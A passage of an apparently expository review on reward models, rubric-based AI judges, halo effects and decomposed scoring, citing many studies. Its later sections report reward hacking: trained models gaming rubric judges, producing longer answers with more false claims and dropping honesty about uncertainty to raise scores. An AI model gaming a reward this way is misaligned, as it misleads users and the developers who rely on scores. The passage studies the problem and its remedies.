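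Cousins and colleagues also ask whether a model that obeys their axioms would follow the way people decide or an idealised version of it. The axioms describe a process that people might endorse or wish to follow, but real decisions sometimes violate them. The researchers accept that prediction may be enough for something like a recommender system, but see more need for a model to follow the human process in medicine and sentencing, where people expect an explanation.

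### Does psychological structure improve predictions?

AI answers are text, unlike the lists of features used to describe kidney patients. In *Computational Analysis of 100K Choice Dilemmas*, Bhatia, van Baal and colleagues (2025) tested whether dividing text into attributes helps to predict choices. They collected over 100,000 real dilemmas, such as whether to stay near family or move for a better job, mostly from an advice forum on Reddit. GPT-3.5-turbo described the two options in each dilemma and listed three drawbacks and three benefits of each option. A second model compared these drawbacks and benefits with sentences describing 207 attributes from the psychological literature, including wealth, tradition and loyalty.

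Participants judged 90 percent of the extracted reasons accurate. They also agreed with the attribute coding 98.5 percent of the time, but this was an easy test. They had to say which of two reasons fitted an attribute better, and the researchers had picked one from the 20 most similar reasons in the dataset and the other from the 20 least similar.

In the first prediction study, 300 people rated their preferences in eight dilemmas that set family closeness against financial prudence. The researchers fitted a model to each person's ratings, using a weighted sum of a reduced version of the 207 attributes. This model accounted for 24 percent of the variation in that person's ratings, compared with 14 percent for a model based on the unstructured text. A second study, on marriage and money, gave nearly the same result.

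Random attributes also reached 14 percent, which Bhatia and colleagues attribute to overfitting. With eight ratings, a single meaningless predictor accounts for one seventh of the variation on average, or about 14 percent. The text model therefore did no better than chance, and the 24 percent figure overstates how well the attributes would predict new ratings. The attributes still had a clear advantage, because all the models had the same number of adjustable parameters.

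In a second, more convincing analysis, the researchers predicted people's ratings of one dilemma from the same people's ratings of dilemmas with similar attributes. This accounted for 14 percent of the variation in the first study and 17 percent in the second, while age and gender or random attributes accounted for less than 2 percent. Preferences evidently carry over between dilemmas that involve similar attributes, as a structured reward model assumes. But Bhatia and colleagues changed only the information that went into the weighted sum and did not test other ways of combining it, so their results support the choice of attributes more than the use of addition.

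They also asked about 300 people per study to list their thoughts while considering one dilemma. The thoughts resembled the attributes extracted from that dilemma more than those extracted from other dilemmas, and the balance of costs and benefits in the thoughts accounted for 42 and 32 percent of the variation in preferences. But participants classified their thoughts as costs or benefits only after choosing, so the choice may have influenced the classification. When a language model classified the thoughts instead, the figures fell to 34 and 17 percent. Like other self-reports, the lists may omit influences that people did not notice.

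How much structure helps depends on the amount of data. Suppose a structured model has 5 adjustable numbers and a slightly wrong rule, which adds 0.02 to its squared error however much data there is. A flexible model has 100 adjustable numbers and no such flaw. If the noise has a variance of 1, each adjustable number adds roughly 1/*n* to the error, where *n* is the number of observations:

| Observations | Structured model's added error | Flexible model's added error |
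|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.030 | 0.200 |
| 4,750 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 50,000 | 0.020 | 0.002 |

A theory can thus improve predictions when data are scarce even if it is wrong, and limit them when data are plentiful even if it is roughly correct. Cousins and colleagues trained their models on 10 to 100 choices and found that the two-stage model reached high accuracy with fewer choices than the others, most clearly for the simulated judges. This helps a developer who wants to learn one user's preferences from a few dozen comparisons, but it matters less for a general reward model trained on hundreds of thousands.

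Research on gambles gives mixed evidence on whether theory still improves predictions when there is plenty of data. Joshua Peterson and colleagues (2021) ran what was then the largest experiment on risky choice and trained neural networks under constraints taken from theories of decision-making. The less constrained networks needed more data but eventually predicted better. Ori Plonsky and colleagues (2025) used a behavioural theory's predictions as inputs to a flexible machine-learning model. This hybrid predicted more accurately than neural networks trained on extensive data, and also did well in experimental settings it had not been fitted to. Theory can therefore remain useful in large datasets, but the hybrid can correct the theory wherever it fails. Its success doesn't show that people follow the theory's steps, still less those of the machine-learning model.

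### When prediction is not enough

A developer who only wants to predict verdicts can often ignore how people reach them. But developers use reward models to train systems to give good answers, including answers better than any the annotators saw, so they need to know which influences on a verdict reflect what people value and which reflect mistakes.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann examined this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They treat behaviour π as the result of a reward *R*, which is what the person values, and a planner *p*, which is the way the person turns values into choices:

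$$\pi = p(R)$$

Observers see only π. Suppose an annotator always chooses the longer answer. At least four combinations of values and planner lead to this behaviour.

| What the annotator values | How the annotator chooses |
|---|---|
| Length | Picks the best answer |
| Brevity | Picks the worst answer |
| Nothing | Follows a habit of picking the longer answer |
| Correctness | Picks what seems best, but takes length as a sign of correctness |

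More choices of the same kind can't help, because all four accounts predict every one of them. Preferring the simplest account seems a natural way out, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that it fails. They measure the complexity *K* of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies it. Any program for *p* and *R* also yields the behaviour, so apart from a small constant *c* it can't be shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone:

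$$K(p, R) \ge K(\pi) - c$$

A program that reproduces an annotator's choices needs only a few extra lines to describe the annotator as someone who always picks the option they value most, always picks the one they value least, or acts only from habit. These accounts are almost as simple as any account of the choices can be. An account in which the annotator values correctness but trusts length too much must also specify what counts as a mistake, so it will usually be longer. Simplicity alone gives no reason to prefer it, however plausible it is.

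Ordinary reward models avoid this problem by using the Bradley-Terry formula, which assumes that whatever reliably makes an answer win is valuable and that only random slips are mistakes. Even a reward model that outputs one number without any stages therefore relies on a very simple theory of how people choose. That theory can fail. Hosking and colleagues' annotators overlooked errors in assertive answers, so a model that predicted their choices perfectly would reward assertiveness.

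Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan (2022) found that a nearly correct theory of human choice does not always lead to nearly correct values. They constructed small biases in behaviour that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But they also identified conditions, which they consider reasonable, under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the assumed human model.

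The Bradley-Terry formula illustrates how both can happen. If an answer wins 50.9 percent of comparisons when the assumed model of the annotators implies 50 percent, its inferred lead changes by only 0.04. If it wins 99.9 percent when the model implies 99 percent, the lead changes by 2.3, although the gap is 0.9 percentage points in both cases. When an answer wins nearly every comparison, a tiny error in the assumed rate of annotator mistakes can greatly change the inferred strength of their preferences.

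Even a modest error can matter once a developer trains another system to maximise the reward. Suppose length has an effective weight of 0.31 in people's verdicts, as in an earlier example, and the developer assumes that 0.25 of this comes from people mistaking length for quality, leaving 0.06 as a real preference for length. If the mistaken part is actually 0.35, the real preference is −0.04, so people slightly prefer shorter answers. This error of 0.10 means training will push the system towards longer answers when it should push it towards shorter ones.

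### Evidence beyond choices

Response times can help distinguish between decision rules that predict the same choices. In drift-diffusion models, a person accumulates evidence until it clearly favours one option, so close decisions take longer. Answers A and B from the first section differ by only 0.1 in their weighted totals but by three points in correctness. Someone who adds up the weighted scores should therefore decide slowly, while someone who decides by correctness should quickly choose A. Cousins and colleagues' drift-diffusion model used response times but predicted choices no better than their two-stage model. Response times could still reveal which pairs people find difficult.

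Eye-tracking or scrolling data offer another way to check how annotators reach their judgments. An annotator who rejects any answer with a serious factual error has no reason to read on after finding one, while an annotator who weighs strengths against weaknesses does. The data could show where each stops reading, although people also stop because they are tired or continue because they feel they should. Eye-tracking studies of simpler choices have produced conflicting results, so a developer should not expect one clear pattern.

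The most relevant test for reward models is how well they predict choices on new tasks. A researcher could fit several models to choices between ordinary answers, then use them to predict choices between answers written to separate qualities that normally go together, such as a short correct answer and a long incorrect one. The researcher should record each model's predictions before collecting the new choices. Otherwise, the researcher could adjust a flexible model to fit those choices and mistake the fit for a successful prediction.

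None of this evidence can by itself show whether a step in someone's judgment is a mistake. Eye movements might show that an annotator glanced at an answer's length and chose the longer one within two seconds, but not whether the annotator likes long answers or was using length as a shortcut to quality. A researcher could point out the errors in the longer answer and let the annotator choose again. If the annotator switched, concluding that correctness was what mattered all along would require assuming that people's informed second choices express their values better than their first.

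## Do AI judges score more accurately when the judgment is split into parts?

A developer can have an AI judge score each criterion in a separate call, without seeing its verdicts on the others. Researchers can also run the same judge on the same answers under several procedures and compare the results with human scores.

Their findings seem to conflict, partly because "splitting the judgment" can mean any of these:

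- The developer lists the criteria in the prompt but asks for one overall score. WildBench, a test of chatbots, gives the judge a checklist and asks for a score from 1 to 10.
- The judge scores each criterion in a call of its own, as in Autorubric.
- A formula, rather than the judge, combines the scores.

A developer can calculate the score with a formula without making a separate call for each criterion. In *Prosa* (2026), a test based on Brazilian users' chats, the judge answers yes or no to every criterion in a single call, and a program computes the share of yes answers across the whole test. A question with ten criteria therefore counts twice as much as one with five.

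*AutoSCORE* (2025) splits grading into two calls without using a formula to calculate the score. The first call extracts the parts of a student's answer that are relevant to the rubric, and the second uses them to decide the score. With GPT-4o and two Llama models, this was mostly more accurate than a single call on four sets of school answers. The method was meant to make the model follow a human-like grading process, but greater accuracy doesn't show that it did, since the extra call also gives the model more computation.

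### What an answer contains and what it omits

Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, used neither separate calls nor a formula. The judge saw a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and decided in one call whether the reference supported the candidate fully, partially or not at all. Zhang compared four designs:

- Candidate split: the judge lists the claims in the candidate and checks each against the reference.
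- Holistic rubric: the judge considers correctness, completeness and unsupported detail without listing claims.
- Reference split: the judge lists the claims in the reference and checks whether the candidate covers each one.
- Both splits: the judge makes both lists.

Zhang built the correct labels from three public datasets, using 200 questions from each and two candidate answers per question. One candidate was always an exact copy of the reference answer, labelled "supported". For ASQA, whose ambiguous questions have several answers, and QAMPARI, whose answers are long lists, the other candidate contained only the first half of the answers and was labelled "partially supported". For TruthfulQA, the other candidate was usually a common misconception, labelled "unsupported".

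The table shows the percentage of ASQA candidates that each judge labelled correctly.

| | Candidate split | Holistic rubric | Reference split | Both splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus-4.6 | 77.8 | 85.0 | 97.5 | 90.0 |
| Sonnet-4.6 | 71.5 | 81.0 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.5 | 72.0 | 93.3 | 80.3 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0 | 69.8 | 86.8 | 75.5 |

Judges scored 12.5 to 21.3 percentage points higher with the reference split than with the holistic rubric, and 7.25 to 15.5 points lower with the candidate split. Two of the judges did little better with the candidate split than the 50 percent they would have scored by calling everything "supported."

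The reason is that a list of the claims an answer makes can't show what the answer leaves out. If *C* is the set of claims in the candidate and *R* the set in the reference, the two splits measure different things:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|C \cap R|}{|C|}, \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{|C \cap R|}{|R|}$$

Suppose the reference makes four claims and the candidate repeats two of them. Its precision is 2/2, so the candidate split shows no errors, even though the candidate covers only 2/4 of the reference's claims. The judge can catch a misconception by checking it against the reference, which is probably why the candidate split did well on TruthfulQA. It scored 96 to 98 percent, against 93 to 97 for the holistic rubric, and its lead was statistically significant for two of the four judges.

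The reference split has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't penalize claims the candidate invents. A candidate that repeats all four reference claims and invents a fifth has full coverage but a precision of 4/5. Zhang's constructed candidates included none like this, so the reference split scored high on a test that could not detect its main fault.

The form the judge fills in may matter as much as the instruction to split. In a check on 50 ASQA candidates, Zhang kept the holistic instructions but used the candidate split's form, which has fields for supported and unsupported claims but none for missing ones. Opus-4.6 labelled 40 correctly, compared with 44 on the holistic form and 39 with the candidate split. For GPT-4.1, the corresponding figures were 31, 36 and 29. The differences are small, but they suggest that much of the holistic rubric's advantage came from having a place to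 record omissions. All the forms also asked for the verdict first, whereas Kahneman advises delaying it, so the lists could not affect the verdict unless the judge worked through the claims before filling in the form.

The best design also depends on what the label means. Zhang labelled 60 candidates by hand and disagreed with the constructed labels on nine. All nine were half-answers from ASQA that Zhang considered supported because everything in them was true. One gave the date the states ratified the 13th Amendment but left out its passage. Under this looser standard, the candidate split beat the holistic rubric by one or two candidates for every judge, and the reference split fell from first place to last. A judge that overlooks omissions gets those nine wrong only under the strict standard. One person's labels for 60 candidates can't show which standard most readers would apply.

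Rubrics for reward models usually resemble the reference split, because someone writes down what a good answer should contain before seeing the answer. A criterion such as "mentions the main side effects" helps the judge catch an omission. A judge that only extracts and checks the claims in an answer would miss the omission, and so would reward short, safe answers.

### One rubric in one prompt

The RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, compared methods that differ more widely. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, tested five:

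1. Single rubric: the judge reads the whole rubric in one prompt and gives one score.
2. Metaprompting: a language model first rewrites the rubric in more detail.
3. List of items: the judge gives each item 0 or 1 in a separate call, and a program adds them up.
4. Criteria decomposition: a language model turns the rubric into criteria and subcriteria, and an algorithm finds the weights that work best on 85 synthetic answers.
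5. Prompt optimisation: a program called DSPy adjusts the prompt to reduce errors on synthetic answers.

They used four benchmarks with human grades: school essays, answers to biology questions, records of AI agents trying to order DNA, and chatbots' responses to harmful requests. They tried each splitting method on only two of them. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the scoring scale, first with the single rubric and then with the split.

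| | Essays, weighted criteria | Harmful requests, weighted criteria | Biology, list of items | DNA orders, list of items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 13.4 → 13.6 | 9.8 → 23.5 | 12.0 → 14.4 | 3.8 → 8.6 |
| GPT-4o | 11.9 → 15.5 | 10.5 → 19.6 | 13.1 → 14.6 | 4.5 → 7.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12.8 → 14.2 | 11.4 → 21.8 | 15.2 → 13.6 | 4.1 → 8.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.9 → 16.7 | 14.6 → 25.1 | 17.5 → 14.8 | 10.5 → 13.1 |
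| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.6 → 18.0 | 13.3 → 38.7 | 26.3 → 15.5 | 6.0 → 8.1 |

Splitting the judgment into parts raised the error in 17 of 20 comparisons. The table is better evidence for this than the report's headline claim that the single rubric reduced errors by 9 to 25 percentage points. That figure compares the five models with weaker ones that also used a single rubric, so it measures the difference between models rather than methods.

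Dev and colleagues think the weighted criteria fitted the synthetic essays too closely. Their figures are consistent with this. With the same arrangement of criteria, error rose from 9.0 percent on synthetic essays to 14.2 percent on real ones for GPT-4.1 mini, from 10.9 to 16.7 for GPT-4o mini, and from 11.0 to 18.0 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. However, they don't report how the single rubric did on the synthetic essays, which may have been easier to grade.

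Overfitting probably doesn't fully explain the results for harmful requests, where the damage was greatest. That rubric consists largely of conditions that a response must meet to score above zero. For instance, a harmful response that doesn't do what the user asked scores zero. If a response meets two of three equally weighted criteria, a weighted sum gives it 67 percent, while a person applying the rubric gives it zero. The weighted sum causes this error even if the judge scores every criterion correctly.

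The three exceptions all involve biology answers and the smaller or weaker models. The biology rubrics list up to 22 items worth one point each, so the experts also graded by adding up the items. Dev and colleagues suggest that smaller models struggle with many criteria in one prompt. With only 48 answers, most of these differences could be due to chance, but Claude 3.5 Haiku's improvement is large. All five models are now well behind the best, so a current judge may be able to handle a list that overloaded one of them.

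### Separate calls

In essay scoring, other differences can easily be mistaken for an effect of splitting. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) measured agreement with human scores by quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large gaps more than small ones and equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached 0.60 when it gave each essay one overall score. It reached at most 0.41 on a dataset with three attributes and 0.32 on one with six.

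But these figures come from different essays, students and human raters. The model also scored the six-attribute essays more harshly, averaging 0.66 points below people on a 1-to-5 scale. That gap lowers kappa even if the model ranks the essays correctly.

The same study's comparison of shorter and longer descriptions of the criteria is cleaner, because it used the same essays for both. Giving Llama 3.1 70B the full rubric text instead of a short instruction raised its agreement on overall scores from 0.53 to 0.60. On the other two datasets, where the model scored several attributes, giving it the full text instead of only the attributes' names lowered agreement from 0.41 to 0.39 and from 0.32 to 0.24.

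Models were often especially harsh on grammar and conventions. If this lowers every essay's total by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change, but requiring a minimum grammar score would exclude too many essays.

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, compared judging in one call with judging in separate calls, keeping the criteria and responses the same. In one task, the judge answered yes-or-no questions about whether a response had followed each part of an instruction. When GPT-4o answered all the questions in one call, it leaned heavily towards yes, and its rank agreement with experts was 0.167 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship). With a separate call for each question, agreement rose to 0.464. Llama 3.1 70B improved from 0.166 to 0.445.

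Separate calls helped less with essays. Across 13 comparisons of individual attributes, they significantly improved Llama's agreement with people in 11 and never significantly reduced it. They significantly improved GPT-4o's agreement in six and significantly reduced it in four.

Even with separate calls, scoring by parts did not beat a single overall score in the instruction task, where GPT-4o's overall scores reached 0.536 and Llama's 0.470. The results of the two methods are not strictly comparable, because Huynh and colleagues compared overall scores with people's overall scores and part scores with people's part scores. They also suspect that the formula contributed to this result, because it counted every yes equally although some parts of an instruction matter more than others.

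Newer judges seem less sensitive to whether the judgment is split. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash make 5,003 judgments from nine sets of human-graded answers, once with a separate call for each criterion and once with the whole rubric in one call. Their main conclusions about how these judges compare with cheaper classifiers were the same both times. Separate calls required 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, largely because the judge has to write a verdict on every criterion either way.

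### Halo effects in AI judges

The usual argument for separate calls is that they prevent a halo effect. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) studied 12 AI judges that scored 977 Brazilian practice essays on five attributes. Good writers tend to do well on every attribute, so Sunkavalli used a statistical model to predict each score from the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and the attribute's difficulty, then measured how strongly the remaining errors were correlated. The correlation averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49.

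At first this looked worse than the halo of trained human raters, but the human figures came from other essays with other attributes. When 11 of the judges scored the same essays as the human raters, the order reversed:

| | AI judges, median | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| First essay set | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Second essay set | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The method may partly explain the reversal. The model estimated each essay's quality from all 13 raters together, and 11 of them were AI judges. A person who thought better of an essay than the AI judges did would score above the prediction on every attribute, which looks like a halo effect even if the person judged each attribute separately. When Sunkavalli analysed the same people without the AI judges, their leftover correlations were only 0.00 to 0.26, which is consistent with this explanation. Sunkavalli considers it unresolved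 whether AI judges or people show more halo.

The effect of separate calls is clearer, because that comparison involves the same judges and the same essays. For six cheaper judges, scoring each attribute in its own call reduced the median leftover correlation from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved. Suppose each leftover error consists of a shared part *H* and an independent part *e*, as in the earlier account of the halo effect. The correlation is then

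$$\rho = \frac{\text{var}(H)}{\text{var}(H) + \text{var}(e)}$$

With var(*e*) set to 1, a correlation of 0.31 implies a shared variance of 0.45, and a correlation of 0.16 implies 0.19. Averaging five scores leaves an error variance of 0.45 + 0.2 = 0.65 in the first case and 0.19 + 0.2 = 0.39 in the second, which is 40 percent lower. This assumes that separate calls don't make the individual scores noisier.

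Some halo effect probably remains when the judge scores each quality in a separate call, because it still reads the whole essay each time. It can't see its earlier scores, but it can form much the same overall impression again.

### How much carries over from people

The human research suggests two advantages of judging by parts. One is that adding up several ratings makes a person's judgment steadier, but AI judges need this less because they are already steady. With random variation switched off, Sunkavalli's six cheaper judges gave almost the same total each time they scored an essay (a reliability of 0.90 to 1.00). But all 12 judges' totals correlated with human scores at only 0.47 to 0.56, and their average scores differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Averaging repeated scores can't correct errors that a judge makes every time.

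The other advantage of a formula is that it applies the same weights to every case. Even a perfectly repeatable judge can weight correctness heavily in one essay and lightly in the next, so a formula can still help. Huynh and colleagues offer some indirect evidence on whether it would help AI judges more than people. In the instruction task, the experts' part scores and overall scores agreed at 0.53 to 0.55. With separate calls and no examples in the prompt, GPT-4o's agreed at 0.64 and Llama's at 0.53. These judges' overall scores followed their part scores about as closely as the experts' did, or more closely, so a formula would not obviously improve their consistency more than it improves people's.

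McMackin and Slovic found that explicit reasoning helps with some tasks and hurts with others. Zhang's results are roughly similar, since the best design depended on the dataset and the meaning of the label. But the causes may differ. Wilson and Schooler thought that people who search for reasons settle on those that are easy to put into words. The candidate split fails for the simpler reason that the judge makes the wrong list.

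Giving each attribute to a different judge would probably help less with AI than with people, because different AI judges tend to make the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch looked at cases where Jev, a fast classifier that returns probabilities instead of written reasons, was most confident and wrong. On rubrics with graded scales, three language models from different companies gave the same wrong verdict as Jev 96 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if their errors were independent. The judges made the same mistakes whether they read one criterion at a time or the whole rubric.

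## What happens when a model is trained against a score built from parts?

In a typical training method, a model writes 8 or 16 answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes the answers with above-average scores more likely. After hundreds of steps, the model may write kinds of answers that no annotator has judged.

Training can therefore turn a rare error in the reward model into a common one. Suppose one answer in 100 uses a trick that always earns an undeserved top score. Only about 2 percent of random pairs include such an answer, so the trick can lower the reward model's accuracy by at most two percentage points. But a developer who picks the highest-scoring of 256 answers will pick one that uses the trick 92 percent of the time (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶).

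Training that raises the score can also worsen a quality that nobody scores. Suppose the readers of Answers A and B also value honesty about uncertainty and give it a fifth of their total weight. The other three attributes share the rest in the usual proportions of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The reward model scores only those three.

| | Correctness | Completeness | Clarity | Honesty about uncertainty (unscored) | Reward | Value to readers |
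|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 9 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 7.2 | 7.36 |
| Answer B | 6 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 7.1 | 6.88 |
| An answer after training | 9 | 8 | 7 | 2 | 8.3 | 7.04 |

The reward model ranks A and B as readers would, so a test on these two answers reveals no fault. The trained model then writes a third answer, which covers more material and leaves out every "probably". Its reward is 1.1 higher than A's, but its value to readers is 0.32 lower. With these weights, readers are worse off whenever the model gains less than a quarter of a point of reward for each point of honesty it gives up.

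### Adding up the criteria or letting a judge combine them

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the training experiment closest to the psychologists' comparison of analytic and holistic judgment. They collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts with reference answers. For each prompt, OpenAI's o3-mini or GPT-4o used the reference answer to write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria, each labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall. For a question about treating a patient's acidosis, one essential criterion was that the answer recommend about 150 mEq of bicarbonate over the first four hours.

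The study turned the criteria into a reward in two ways. In the explicit version, GPT-4o-mini checked each criterion, and a formula averaged the results, with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.8 for pitfalls. In the implicit version, the same judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer one rating from 1 to 10. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with each reward and with three simpler ones for comparison.

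They tested the medical models on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, which uses criteria written by physicians, and the science models on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. The table shows the scores in percent.

| Reward used in training | HealthBench | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| One rating, no rubric | 24.9 | 34.1 |
| One rating, judge sees the reference answer | 31.6 | 37.8 |
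| Four generic criteria, added up | 24.7 | 34.9 |
| o3-mini's criteria, added up | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| o3-mini's criteria, combined by the judge | 31.1 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4o's criteria, added up | 29.8 | 30.3 |
| GPT-4o's criteria, combined by the judge | 31.9 | 36.6 |

The judge's combination beat the formula in all four comparisons, by 5.5 and 2.2 percentage points on HealthBench and by 5.3 and 6.3 on GPQA Diamond. The GPQA results are less certain because the standard deviation between repeated runs was as high as five points. The best HealthBench result was 28 percent higher, in relative terms, than the result without a rubric. But it was only 0.4 points higher than the result from showing the judge the reference answer, so much of the benefit may come from the reference answer rather than from dividing it into criteria. In a separate experiment, HealthBench scores were 31.1 to 34.2 percent with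 rubrics that models wrote without reference answers, compared with 35.9 percent with rubrics based on reference answers.

Meehl's successors found that a fixed formula usually matches or beats a person who combines the same information. Gunjal and colleagues' result is compatible with this, because a model trained against a consistent formula can learn exactly what earns points, a problem that doesn't arise in prediction. The formula may also have done worse because the pitfalls, which made up 13 to 15 percent of the criteria, were worded inconsistently. One medical pitfall describes a fault (the answer "does not mention" a risk), while a science pitfall describes the absence of one (the answer "must not" make a certain assumption). A formula that treats every pitfall alike scores one of these backwards, whereas a judge can tell from the wording what each is for.

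HealthBench also adds up points for separate criteria, so the test probably did not favour the judge. Because it scores only those criteria, it can miss damage to other qualities.

### Ties

Yes-or-no criteria often give different answers the same score. If correctness is weighted 0.5, completeness 0.3 and clarity 0.2, an answer that is only correct scores 0.5, and so does one that is complete and clear but wrong. If all the answers to a prompt tie, none is above average, and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

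Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRIC-ARROW*, encountered ties in 140 of 488 comparisons on InfoBench and 115 of 444 on IFBench, two tests of how well models follow instructions. Their remedy uses the judge's probabilities for the words "true" and "false" at the point where it gives its verdict on criterion *k*:

$$d_k = p_k^{\text{true}} - p_k^{\text{false}}$$

The weighted average then uses *d_k* in place of 1 or 0. If the judge gives one answer a 95 percent probability of being correct and another 60 percent, the answers score 0.9 and 0.2 on correctness.

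This scoring picked the right answer in 98 of the 140 ties on InfoBench and 68 of the 115 on IFBench. Jiang and colleagues compared it with random numbers, but these also scrambled the comparisons that had not been ties. A fairer alternative is to toss a coin for only the ties. That would get about 382 of the 488 InfoBench comparisons right, against 408 for the probabilities, and about 312 of the 444 on IFBench, against 315. The probabilities therefore clearly helped on InfoBench but made almost no difference on IFBench. They also measure how sure the judge is, not how good the answer is, so a confident tone might raise them even if the answer is no better.

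Jiang and colleagues alternate between training one model to write rubrics and training another to apply them. Both models earn reward when the resulting scores favour the answer people preferred, and the rubric writer loses reward for long or repetitive rubrics. Training therefore favours short lists of criteria that help predict people's choices, whether or not people had those criteria in mind.

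### Is a structured score harder to exploit?

Over-optimisation occurs when a model's reward keeps rising while the quality of its answers stalls or falls. *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of whether a score built from parts reduces this problem. A language model scored answers on 13 features, such as factuality, readability and excessive length, and a logistic regression found the weights that best predicted which answer won each comparison.

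Go and colleagues used an existing reward model as a known standard, the "gold" judge, and trained both structured and one-number reward models on its choices. Each model then picked the best of up to 256 answers. As the number of answers grew, every model's scores diverged from the gold scores, but the gap was smaller for the structured models.

In another test, each reward model picked one of 16 answers, and the AI model Claude 2 judged that pick against a random answer from the same set. On one dataset, the structured model's picks won 74 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for a single-score model built on the same language model. On a second dataset, the figures were 58 and 56 percent, a difference within the margin of error.

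The advantage may come more from simplicity than from structure, since the structured model had only 14 parameters to fit and the one-number model had about three billion. Choosing from ready-made answers is also a milder test of a score than training against it, because the model that writes the answers never adapts to the score.

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) traces over-optimisation to errors among the highest-scoring answers, the ones that training makes more common. It presents rubrics as an effective remedy because a few examples are enough to write a general principle. Adding 5,000 comparisons of answers from other models did not help a Bradley-Terry reward model guide training, although other developers have succeeded with up to 20 million comparisons. *Chasing the Tail* acknowledges that its weighted average is not the best way to combine the criteria.

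Jiang and colleagues compared their rubric-based system, RUBRIC-ARROW, with Skywork, a reward model that gives each answer a single score. When each picked from a growing number of answers to 100 prompts, Skywork's picks got worse once there were more than eight candidates, while RUBRIC-ARROW's stayed close to the best available. The picks of Rubric-RM, another rubric-based system, also got worse after eight, so using a rubric is not enough to prevent this. Full training with RUBRIC-ARROW raised a model's average across six measures from 56.1 to 65.4, compared with 63.0 for Skywork.

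ArmoRM, the model with 19 attributes and a gating layer, did not consistently beat Skywork either. Models trained on pairs of high- and low-scoring answers averaged 76.0 on IFEval, a test of instruction following, whichever of the two reward models was used. Those trained with ArmoRM scored higher on InfoBench (83.5 to 82.0) but lower on tests of general chat (43.2 to 47.9). The reward models in these comparisons also differ in their training data and underlying language models, so none of the gaps measures the effect of structure alone.

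### When the score rises and the answers get worse

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also scored the model's answers to a separate set of medical prompts. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score for the same answers climbed to 72 percent. In a similar experiment on science, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. Greater strictness alone would lower the stronger judge's scores throughout, but it would not make them fall while the training judge's scores rose.

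Yang and colleagues leave out a random 30 to 50 percent of the criteria at each step, so that no trick earns points every time. On the science test, leaving out about half reduced the fall from 21.5 to 16.4 points. Every criterion is equally likely to be left out, so this gain does not come from prioritizing the criteria better.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated the judge's mistakes from gaps in the rubric. They measured the mistakes as the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that three stronger judges all rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent during medical training. It rose by about as much when they trained models two and four times as large. With a better training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent. Both judges made the same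 kinds of mistakes, such as crediting an answer that met only one of a criterion's two requirements, or inferring a claim the answer never made.

Using a better judge did not solve the other problem. With the rubric, the three strong judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of medical prompts, but without it they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 percent. The table shows their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

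| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, and only 8.6 percent rewarded them for avoiding errors or other faults. It is easier to list the facts an answer should include than all the ways it could mislead. The trained model's answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more claims overall, including more false ones.

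However, these judges still had a partial rubric. Their instructions named five qualities, including conciseness and relevance, and told them to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Part of the reversal may therefore come from replacing one rubric with another that penalises the trained model's style. A comparison by human readers with no rubric would be more convincing.

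### Sums and cutoffs in training

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports the most direct test of the combination rule. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts and kept the wording of the criteria fixed while changing how they combined the criteria into a reward. An AI judge then scored the trained models on "coverage", using detailed criteria like those in training, and on "appropriateness", using physician-written criteria left out of training. One of the physicians' criteria was whether the answer clearly tells a patient to seek emergency care.

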